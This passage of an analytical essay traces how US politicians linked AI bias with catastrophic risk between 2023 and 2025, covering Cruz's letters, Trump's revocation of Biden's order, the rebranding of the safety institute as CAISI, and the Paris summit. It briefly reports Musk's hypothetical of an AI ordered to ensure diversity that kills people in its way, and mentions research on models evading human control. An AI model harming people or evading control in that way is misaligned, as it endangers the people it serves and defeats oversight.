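Cruz had better evidence for his complaint about NIST, which had just published guidance listing twelve risks of generative AI, including help with chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias and environmental damage. According to MeriTalk, he singled out misinformation, environmental impacts and the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases", and called the US AISI "radical". Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill with Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic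 chair, described it as a way to keep America's lead through voluntary standards and did not try to defend work on bias. Cantwell also stressed that the institute's guidelines and tests were voluntary. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but also accepted a Cruz amendment on race and sex.

### The letter to RAND

On 13 September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, Cruz wrote to Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, a large non-profit research organisation that had helped to draft Biden's order. In the headline of his press release, carried in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he accused industry of having a part in "AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda". "AI czar" was his name for Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate for president.

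The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) also published, begins with social media. Cruz wrote that the Biden administration had run a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", quoting a dissent in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where the majority of the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing. He cited posts about the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, and a White House adviser's demands over posts about climate change. He argued that officials had missed the chance to control social media in its infancy and saw AI as a second chance.

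In London in November 2023, Harris had asked people to count harms to individuals as "existential" too. Cruz's letter quoted remarks she made to reporters at Bletchley the next day, about misinformation as a danger to democracy, and introduced them as her account of AI's "existential threats". Readers of the letter would gather that the administration used the term existential risk to mean speech it disliked. Harris had broadened the word to draw attention to people AI was already harming, and Cruz could use the broader meaning to undermine the narrower one.

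Section 4 of the order directed NIST to develop safety standards, and Cruz interpreted "safety" there using the broad definition from Harris's London speech. His footnote for the definition cites *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, in Tech Policy Press. He then wrote that companies would have to report how well their models met "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards", citing Sections 4.2 and 4.4, the two parts of the order that bear most directly on catastrophic risk.

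| Cruz's claim | What Biden ordered | How well the claim fits |
|---|---|---|
| Officials can monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model" | Section 4.2: reports from companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, dual-use foundation models | Right about intentions, wrong about "all companies" |
| Companies must report how far a model conforms to woke standards | Section 4.2: the results of red-teaming and the steps a company took to improve them, with no pass mark and no power to block a release | Fits only if NIST had made bias part of its testing guidance |
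| Section 4.4 supports the same claim | Section 4.4: studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Does not fit, since the section says nothing about bias or speech |
| The government will decide "what content Americans can see and share" | Section 4.5: a study of ways to label and detect AI-made content, and guidance on labels for the government's own content | Does not fit, although the study was also to cover ways of stopping fake explicit images, the target of Cruz's own bill |
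| NIST's idea of safety is the one Harris gave | Section 4.1: testing guidance with a focus on areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and a supplement on generative AI to NIST's risk framework | Fits in part, because the framework deals with bias, although Harris's definition is not in the order |

The charge against Section 4.4 is wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, read the order's biosecurity provisions as a sign that the White House considered biological risk a major concern for AI safety. The charge against Section 4.2 has a small basis, because Biden's definition of red-teaming included discriminatory outputs. NIST could later have told laboratories to test for bias, and the results would have gone to the government, but the tests that companies had to report in the meantime did not include bias.

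Cruz did not quote a test that might have helped his argument more. Companies had to report whether people could use a model "to influence real or virtual events", which an official worried about propaganda could have read as covering political persuasion.

Cruz used "woke" in the letter, but his argument was hardly about fairness between groups. He did not discuss hiring, housing or policing, and his examples of suppressed speech were about Covid-19 and climate change. If an association damaged catastrophic-risk work here, it was mainly the one with campaigns against misinformation, which Harris had also included in her definition. Cruz could have made most of the same attack on an order without a civil-rights section, as long as Harris had still talked about disinformation at the summit.

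Cruz's claims about RAND's part in the order were better supported. Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied substantial written drafts, especially for Section 4. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND assisted the White House, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz saw the spokesperson's description as an attempt to play down RAND's role. It is compatible with Politico's report, since recommendations can take the form of drafts, but neither implies that RAND wrote rules about speech.

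Cruz relied on RAND's other work to connect it with censorship. The Department of Homeland Security had given RAND contracts for misinformation research in 2021 and 2022, and an April 2024 RAND paper on generative AI suggested that the government consider basic requirements for content moderation. Cruz presented these projects and the drafting of Section 4 as one agenda. However, RAND is a contractor with many clients, and he offered no evidence that the misinformation research had shaped the weapons provisions.

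### Letters and a staff report after the election

In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, for failing to register as a foreign agent. The Centre began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where academic work on extinction risk started. In his letter, Cruz nonetheless wrote that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". His evidence was that it named unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes the letter at length.

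Almost everything else Cruz objected to was work on catastrophic risk. The Centre was about to hold a conference with the UK AISI on companies' safety frameworks for frontier models, and it had contributed to NIST's draft guidance on misuse of the most powerful models. Cruz disliked this mainly because it was European and, he thought, would lead to heavier regulation and put the United States behind China. His objection to the words "unemployment" and "inequality" turned a dispute about frontier models into one about left-wing politics, but it did not concern fairness between races or sexes.

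Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government were much more concerned with bias. In *Censorship's Next Frontier*, published on 18 December 2024, they accused the Biden administration of pressing companies to build AI that advanced equity and avoided algorithmic discrimination, which they treated as a way of controlling speech. They wanted officials to stay out of companies' decisions about misinformation and bias, and Congress to avoid rules that would give the government leverage over AI developers. Mandatory reports on weapons tests would also give the government leverage, so the staff's remedy covered more than the bias policies they objected to. A day earlier, the House's bipartisan task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, had published a report that discussed civil rights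 and national security in separate chapters.

On 7 April 2025 Cruz wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit that works on data policy. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published the letter and issued a press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, which called the Forum "woke". Cruz complained that the Forum had taken federal grants to support the "equitable use of AI" while encouraging states to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination. He wrote that it backed these laws "with the goal of preventing 'catastrophic events'", the passage in his letters where bias and catastrophe appear closest together.

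The state bills addressed bias and would not have required anyone to test whether a frontier model could help with a weapon. According to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, they generally required developers to give information about their training data to the businesses using their systems, and those businesses would then assess the risk of discrimination. Free-market groups thought this would slow innovation. Consumer groups also disliked the bills because a business could avoid the duties by having a person review the system's decisions, and they feared the reviewer would approve whatever the system produced.

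Cruz also criticised the Forum for belonging to the US AISI's consortium, because NIST had asked members to promote "fairness". More than 200 organisations had joined, including most of the large AI companies, so membership was weak evidence of a political purpose.

According to Cruz, the Forum presented itself as a "neutral facilitator" for state legislators, and in March 2025 it stopped supporting their working group, citing "misperceptions" about the group. He also pointed to changes in a February 2024 announcement, which had said that the Forum's grants would advance the White House order on AI. After Trump told agencies to end equity-related grants, the Forum changed the title to say that the grants advanced "Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI" and removed the references to equity. Cruz called this Orwellian. The change was also prudent for an organisation partly funded by federal grants,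 and it shows how quickly a group could drop the language of 2023 once a connection with Biden's order had become a liability.

### Censorship, incumbents and the network

Critics made three charges in these texts, and each has to be judged separately. The first is that rules against bias are censorship. This is plausible for chatbots, because such rules can change what a model says about race or history, and the Constitution limits the government's power to force that change. It is much less plausible for tenant-screening scores, which contain no opinion for the government to suppress. Cruz did not distinguish between the two. The charge applies to catastrophic risk only if someone defines safety to include fairness or misinformation, as Harris had done.

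Critics also charged that talk of doom protects the leading AI companies. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, argued this in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, before President Biden's executive order on AI. He drew on the economist Bruce Yandle's account of laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because the laws were good for business. Andreessen thought AI had sincere "Baptists" who feared catastrophe and "bootleggers" among company executives who wanted regulation to shield them from competition. He also called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and has no desires.

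Andreessen also wrote that the people worried about hate speech and misinformation had branched off from those worried about extinction and partly taken over their movement, to the original group's frustration. He summed up the newer concern as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will." He knew that the two concerns were separate and rejected each for its own reasons, so taking bias out of the order would not have won him over. In October 2023 his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a long campaign against technology.

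Biden's reporting rule counts against this charge, because its threshold was so high that a start-up would have had nothing to report. Critics could answer that computing gets cheaper, that thresholds can be lowered, and that the leading companies supported making the US AISI permanent. The charge doesn't depend on bias.

The charge that a network of donors and staff was behind it all also did not concern AI bias at first. In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety and about RAND's influence at the agency, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023). RAND had received more than $15 million that year for AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz finances, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to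 tech-linked think tank*. The article adds that many researchers thought effective altruists put too much emphasis on catastrophic risk.

In 2023 critics had objected that the donors were preoccupied with catastrophe. Cruz's letters instead claimed that their money supported the same programme as left-wing rules on speech and inequality. He also told RAND that Open Philanthropy was "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, although he had noted in July that Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook. Some ties were real. Open Philanthropy had once given money to OpenAI, and Matheny had sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but he stepped down in December 2023 and Cruz wrote as if he were still a member. David Sacks later made a similar accusation against Anthropic while advising Trump.

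### Musk's version of the link

Elon Musk, arguing from the right, connects AI bias with catastrophic risk. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that "The danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly." He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training, and the next month he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted to build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. He said such a system would be unlikely to wipe out humanity because it would find human beings an interesting part of the universe.

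Musk argues that training a model to give politically acceptable answers teaches it to put something else above the truth. In his view, this does little harm while the model only answers questions, but a much more powerful system that put the same rule above everything, including human lives, might follow it to an extreme no one intended. His favourite example came from Gemini, which told users it would be wrong to refer to Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, as a man even if that were the only way to stop a nuclear war. He has also imagined a system that is ordered to ensure diversity and decides to get rid of some of the people who stand in the way.

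Researchers on catastrophic risk have long worried that a powerful system might carry out a badly chosen instruction literally, and in Musk's version the instruction is a left-wing one. Like the argument for bridging bias and catastrophic risk, his holds that a fault in today's systems shows that their makers cannot be trusted with stronger ones. It has the same gap. Gemini's answer to a trick question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it could affect a war, and Google's failure with pictures does not show that any model is capable of mass killing. Musk also had a commercial interest, since his company xAI had released the chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" ones.

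Still, Musk's position is evidence against the idea that conservatives had to reject concerns about catastrophic risk once those concerns were linked to bias. After the 2024 election, Americans for Responsible Innovation collected signatures asking Trump to make Musk his special adviser on AI. The Washington Times quoted the group's Satya Thallam, who praised Musk for having "consistently sounded the alarm about AI's potential risks".

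### Motive and timing

The texts are good evidence of how critics linked AI bias with catastrophic risk. Cruz drew on Harris's definition, a phrase from the equity paragraph of Biden's order, and NIST's list of risks to describe the weapons provisions as fairness policy. All three came from people who had deliberately joined the two causes. To that extent, joining them gave opponents their material, and without it Cruz would have had to find something else.

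It is unclear whether the material changed what Trump did, since he made his pledge before Cruz sent his letters. Cruz was writing to a think tank in an election year to demand documents about his opponents' candidate, so he probably chose arguments he expected to work. Several of his objections would also have applied to an order about bioweapons alone. He objected that Congress had not enacted the reporting rules, that they might help large companies, and that they would hold the United States back against China. No critic in these texts says he would have supported the testing if the order had left out bias.

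Cruz's tone has also changed. By the autumn of 2025, he was presenting a framework for AI policy in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, whose headline paired acceleration with managing risk. In 2026 Trump signed an order expanding voluntary national security oversight of advanced models. Some of its tasks are similar to those in the order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

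## What Washington revoked and what it kept in 2025

Cruz had attacked Biden's AI policy as a single scheme. In the six months after Trump took office, his appointees ended some parts of it, kept others and renamed the institute. These decisions are better evidence for judging the four explanations than the critics' letters are, because an official who keeps weapons testing and cancels work on fairness distinguishes between them, whatever he says about them in public.

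### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, through an order that had almost nothing to do with AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 items, between items on Covid vaccination rules and sanctions over the West Bank. The preamble criticises diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI, programmes meant to help under-represented groups), open borders and "climate extremism", and the document mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order.

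Trump seems to have cancelled many of the 78 items simply because Biden had signed them. About a fifth dealt with equity or with particular minorities, and a dozen settled who would run a department or agency if its head could not. The preamble could support the taint explanation, as could Trump's instruction that agencies carry out the revocations by ending "unlawful and radical DEI ideology", but that instruction applied equally to the revocation of the West Bank sanctions. He kept some of Biden's late orders, including one on cybersecurity from January 2025, which he amended in June under a title beginning "Sustaining Select Efforts".

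Trump gave Congress no reason for the revocation either. On 17 March he reported it to House Speaker Mike Johnson because Biden's AI order had amended an older one that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In his letter, Trump added only that the emergency remained in effect.

On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its best-known phrase, about AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", is in the statement of purpose, not the instructions to officials. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new national policy. That policy was to keep America dominant in AI for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

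The policy mentions neither bias nor safety. Under it, an agency could drop fairness guidance for hurting competitiveness and keep a weapons test for helping national security, without deciding whether either was "woke". Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements came out in April and still required agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact decisions.

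The White House gave its reasons in the fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It begins with the complaint that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI development and burdens that would stifle private companies. Ideological bias comes later, as something future American systems must avoid, not as a charge against Biden's order. Fortune pointed out that Trump's order named no existing policy that was holding AI back.

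The fact sheet also credits the 23 January order with revoking Biden's order, which Trump had revoked three days earlier. The error was harmless, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of such documents.

### Staff and research partners

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AISI, left in early February. Senior officials often leave after a change of president, so her departure is weak evidence of why the administration later changed the institute.

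The threat of layoffs later that month was more serious. It came from a government-wide drive by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office Elon Musk was running. The drive first targeted probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have the least job protection, and an institute little more than a year old would have had many of them. Musk had warned for years that AI might destroy humanity, so it seems unlikely that his office singled out the institute for working on that danger.

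Fortune wrote that gutting the institute would fit Trump's dislike of his predecessor's policies. But it would have conflicted with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists and their work on AI at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier.

In March NIST changed its instructions to the outside scientists working with the institute. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a republished Wired report, the new agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. NIST asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also cut references to tools for labelling AI-made content and tracing where it came from.

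The request evidently draws on Trump's January order, repeating two of its three policy goals and omitting national security. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* describes the change as an instruction to remove all such references from the scientists' objectives. Wired describes a narrower change, in which NIST edited a list of skills in an agreement. Partners could presumably still test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

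This edit comes closest of the government's actions in 2025 to the taint explanation, because it removed "AI safety" along with "AI fairness". NIST staff may have thought the two belonged together. They may also have been removing whatever sounded like the previous administration, as the Future of Privacy Forum did when it retitled its grant announcement. The edit also removed "responsible AI", although companies had long used the phrase for their own policies.

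NIST had not asked its partners to stop all work on bias. Researchers can test whether a chatbot leans to the left much as they test whether it treats men and women differently, by asking it many matched questions and comparing the answers. It is harder to decide what a neutral answer would be. In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive was reaching government scientists and their partners, and raised the question of how Republican priorities might shape NIST's evaluations. The agency had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

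### From the US AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick announced that the US AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. To explain the change, he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by these standards.

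The institute's record does not support Lutnick's claim. Its standards were voluntary, so they placed no legal limits on anyone, and he gave no example of censorship. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Trump had complained in Iowa of censorship, as had Cruz in his letter to RAND, and Lutnick applied the same word to an agency that tested AI models for weapons risks.

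Cruz had made the usual argument that safety was a cover for left-wing control of speech, whereas Lutnick said the cover was national security. Yet national security was the part of the institute's work that Lutnick kept. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It would also be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, much the same role that Biden had given the institute in October 2024.

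The word "demonstrable" probably matters because Cruz had dismissed existential dangers as theoretical. Testers can answer that objection by showing that a model can find a software vulnerability. Loss of control is harder to call demonstrable, because in 2025 most of the evidence for it came from artificial scenarios that researchers had built to see what a model would do. Biden's order had included models that might evade human control, but Lutnick's statement did not mention them.

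Lutnick also gave CAISI new tasks. He wanted it to assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors hidden by adversaries, and to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Biden had set up the institute partly to cooperate with other governments on safety, but it would now also argue with them about their rules.

Observers disagreed about how much the institute had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that it was continuing its core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. His group had campaigned to save the institute, so it had reason to treat its survival as a success. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed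 and global competition. MacKenzie's view fits the list of tests better, but Carvao's fits what the list omits, since a government that cares only about risks it can demonstrate will do little about those that might come later.

### The AI Action Plan and the order against "woke AI"

The AI Action Plan, which Trump had asked for in January, was released on 23 July 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). According to the plan, Trump revoked Biden's order because it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The objection was to rules that might have followed, since the order itself had imposed few.

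The plan covers bias and catastrophic risk in separate parts. Under a heading on free speech and American values, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that Dean Ball had criticised for trying to serve every cause at once. CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points, and the government was to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias".

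The plan covers weapons in its part on diplomacy and security. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. According to the plan, dangerous abilities in American models are likely to show what the country's adversaries will soon have, because the United States is ahead. Cruz had treated competition with China as an argument against Biden's safety policy, but in the plan it is a reason to test American models.

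Companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and verify the customer's identity. Biden had made such screening a condition of research grants. Trump's plan recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen, and enforcing the requirement instead of accepting the institutions' word. It also proposed a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

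The plan even includes research that people worried about loss of control had been asking for. It calls the inner workings of frontier systems "poorly understood" and proposes a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces the answers it does), control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would run it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The stated purpose is to make AI dependable enough for military and other high-stakes uses. The plan does not list loss of control as a danger, but researchers studying it could apply for much of the same money.

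Work on fake content also returned, in a narrower form. NIST had cut it from its partners' agreement in March, but in July the plan recommended that the agency consider turning its deepfake detection programme into a formal guideline, because courts might receive forged evidence. Labelling AI-made content had sounded to Cruz like deciding what Americans could see, but helping judges recognise forged recordings did not raise that worry.

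The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the plan. Its response, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, quotes Peter Wildeford, the institute's chief advisory executive, as pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously", though he did not use the word "safety". IAPS had a reason to be polite because it wanted to keep working with the administration, but the plan did contain much of what such groups had asked for.

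On the same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate about history and science and open about uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Trump's examples of biased AI include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, and the answer about misgendering and nuclear war that Musk liked to cite.

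| Part of the order | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Guidance | The budget office issues it within 120 days and makes allowance for technical limits |
| Proof of neutrality | A company can disclose its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), its specifications or its evaluations |
| Trade secrets | Agencies should avoid asking for model weights where practicable |
| Breach of contract | The company has time to correct the problem, and pays the cost of removing the model if the agency ends the contract |
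| National security systems | Exceptions as appropriate |

Trump's order is a rule against AI bias, but its target is nearly the opposite of Biden's. It defines DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex and teaching concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The definition also covers "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", which Biden's lawyers would have opposed too. But the order applies only to what language models write, so it would not help a rental applicant whom tenant-screening software scored unfairly.

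A senior official told reporters that DEI was the "main" target, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump denounced "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" at the signing. In the order, he called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". Harris had stretched the meaning of "existential" in 2023, and Trump also stretched it, applying it to complaints that included a picture of a Viking.

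The order doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, and the plan's passages on weapons don't mention DEI. By July 2025 the administration had therefore separated the two subjects, pursuing its own version of the fight against bias while keeping much of the work on catastrophic risk.

### Kratsios on existential risk

The day after the plan came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and one of its principal authors, spoke to the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, the original report, he said the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST, making it an agency for evaluating the safety of models and using it to run "x-risk evals", or tests for existential risk. "I think we kind of lost our way there," he said. He said NIST should return to writing standards and working out how to measure AI models, and industry could then do its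 own evaluations.

In these remarks, Kratsios objected to work on catastrophic risk itself, or at least to NIST doing it, without raising bias. The administration had put CAISI in charge of testing for weapons risks the day before.

Kratsios explained himself at greater length on 30 July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (transcript in CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). Asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, he said that the federal government had a very important responsibility to evaluate them and had the experts to do it, at the national laboratories and elsewhere. Such tests, he said, still depended on a biologist trying to get something dangerous out of a model. He said NIST's job was to work out how to measure models properly so that others could rely on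 the results.

He called the Biden administration "manically obsessed with existential risk" and said this fear had driven almost all its decisions on AI. Trump's plan, he said, ran to about 30 pages and covered the subject as one item alongside 90 others. He was objecting to how much weight the risk received. Taking bias out of Biden's order would not have met that objection, because catastrophic risk would then have made up a larger share of the order.

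A little later, though, Kratsios came closer than any other official to the taint explanation. He said that when the US AISI began, "no one could really define what safety was", and that some people thought it meant DEI and others chemical and biological weapons. He then described the institute as an attempt to run evaluations around "some of these DEI" and other risks. That description is hard to reconcile with Serena Oduro's account, in which NIST declined to put bias on the working groups' agenda, or with the tests the institute ran in 2024. It also seems inconsistent with his own claim that Biden's people cared only about existential risk.

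Still, the word really was confusing, because Harris had deliberately broadened its meaning. Kratsios could cite that ambiguity as a reason to drop the term, but he thought the testing of dangerous models was worth continuing. Judging by his account, catastrophic-risk work lost its name and some goodwill because the two causes had been joined, but it kept its place in government.

### What ended and what survived

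| Function under Biden | What happened in 2025 | Document | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from frontier developers on training, security and test results | Ended | Order of 20 January | None in the order; burdens on companies and government control, in the fact sheet of 23 January |
| Tests for help with chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Lutnick's statement; AI Action Plan | National security |
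| Tests for cyberattack abilities | Kept | Lutnick's statement; AI Action Plan | National security; protecting companies and infrastructure |
| Voluntary agreements with laboratories | Kept | Lutnick's statement | Giving industry one main contact for testing and research |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Kept, with stronger enforcement recommended | AI Action Plan | Malicious actors might make pathogens |
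| Guidance on bias and equity | Ended as a White House programme; civil-rights statutes unchanged | Orders of 20 and 23 January; NIST's instructions in March | DEI had corrupted institutions; AI should be free of ideological bias |
| Passages on misinformation and diversity in NIST's risk framework | Marked for deletion, along with climate change | AI Action Plan | Free speech and American values |
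| The institute itself | Renamed | Lutnick's statement | Censorship and regulation in the name of national security |

The taint explanation predicted that agencies would drop work on bias and keep or expand weapons testing, and on the whole they did. The exception was the reporting rule, which the administration revoked on its first day and did not restore, although the rule had almost nothing to do with bias.

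Unlike the work that survived, the reporting rule was compulsory. Laboratories could decline an agreement with the institute, but they could not legally refuse to report. On catastrophic risk, then, the administration kept voluntary work and ended mandatory reporting, as one would expect from opponents of regulation.

The simplest reading is that officials objected to the content of the bias work, since the administration presented the deletion of the risk framework's passages on diversity as a free speech measure. Dislike of regulation does not explain the deletion, because most of the bias work was also voluntary and removing the passages relieved companies of very little. Opponents of the state bills that relied on the framework did, however, have a practical reason to want the passages out.

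Each cause therefore seems to have lost something for a different reason. Work on bias lost its guidance because Republicans disliked its purpose, and work on catastrophic risk lost mandatory reporting because they disliked mandates. The treatment of synthetic DNA screening is difficult to reconcile with the taint explanation, under which the reporting rule went only because it was in the same order as the civil-rights provisions. Screening was in that order too, yet the administration took it up again and proposed to make it stricter. Screening burdens universities and DNA suppliers, whereas reporting had burdened AI companies.

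That comparison is also evidence that the administration did not oppose every mandate. It was willing to put conditions on research grants, and the order against "woke AI" put new conditions on companies that sell to the government. Both kinds of condition depend on federal money, so they are milder than a legal duty on a private laboratory, but they show that officials would impose a requirement when they cared about its purpose.

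The commercial explanation fits most of the table, since companies were freed from a duty and kept a useful contact in Washington. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presents the centre's work with the two laboratories as a task Trump had given it in the Action Plan. The order against "woke AI" fits less well, because companies had little reason to want contracts that let agencies charge them for removing a model. But the order's terms were lenient, and a company might satisfy them by publishing instructions it had already written.

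The fourth explanation, hostility to particular people, has little support in these documents. CAISI worked with Anthropic in 2025, as it did with OpenAI, although Anthropic had closer ties to effective altruism than any other large laboratory. Kratsios attacked the previous administration's priorities without naming donors or researchers. Sacks had named them elsewhere, but his complaints do not appear in the official texts.

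### Reasons that changed while the decision did not

Official documents are reliable about what an order cancelled and when, but less so about whether an agency followed its instructions. The Action Plan's measures are "recommended policy actions", and a centre that keeps its tasks on paper may lack the staff to carry them out. NIST's account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore better evidence than Lutnick's list of duties that testing survived.

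The evidence is weakest on motive. Between 2023 and 2025 Trump, his party and his officials gave at least four reasons for revoking Biden's order: censorship, left-wing ideas, burdens on companies and an obsession with existential risk. Trump had decided to revoke it before most of these reasons were given, so they cannot all have caused his decision. The audience may account for some of the variation. Kratsios scorned existential-risk tests in front of a technology trade group but was more careful about weapons at a security think tank. Lutnick praised NIST's scientists when he needed senators' votes, then said in June that their institute's standards held innovators back.

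Between January and July, officials chose not to write a new reporting rule, though they had time to draft one without civil rights provisions and the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used, was still law. Under the Action Plan, CAISI is to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and none of the plan's measures would require a developer to report on a model.

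## The Paris summit and the renaming of Britain's institute

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the third of the summits that had begun at Bletchley Park, calling it the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety". On 14 February, Britain dropped the same word from the name of its AI Safety Institute. France had chosen its name while Biden was still in office, so it can't have been a concession to Trump, although it looked like one because he had been president for less than a month. Britain's change might have been a concession, and the reasons ministers gave do not settle the matter.

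### How the safety summit lost its name

At the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten governments and the European Union agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). In its last clause they looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". The United States was one of the ten, and it agreed to this text more than five months before the election that returned Trump. South Korea had already left "safety" out of the title of its own summit and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda alongside it.

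France had its own reasons. According to Pouget's (2024) commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commission appointed to advise the French government on AI had largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype. The commission suspected that alarm about these dangers helped to justify barriers to entry that would leave AI to the leading companies, most of them American. As one example, it cited Biden's executive order, which called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission described this as an attempt to slow foreign developers, spy on them and reinforce American domination. It seemed to give little weight to the fact that American laboratories also had to report.

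President Emmanuel Macron had long wanted a European "third way" in technology. France also wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris start-up that publishes many of its models openly and whose founders included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. France had nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules on the most powerful systems.

Anne Bouverot, who jointly led the commission, later organised the summit. By late July 2024 she was asking for "concrete action", according to the headline of Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). She later explained the summit's name in a podcast interview, which Neuillé (2025) quoted in *From Safety To Action* shortly before the summit. She said that talk of safety tends to concentrate on risks and keeps people from "being on the front foot". She also thought that a third summit had to show it was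 more than a meeting. Her programme made safety part of trust, one of its five themes. The others were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

Bouverot's commission in France wanted policy to address concentrated power over AI, disruption at work and the erasure of languages and cultures, and it thought existential risk too hypothetical to drive policy. Harris had broadened the list of harms in London so that present harms could be considered alongside catastrophic ones, but the commission used a broad list to move catastrophic risk off the agenda, which did little to advance the issue of AI bias.

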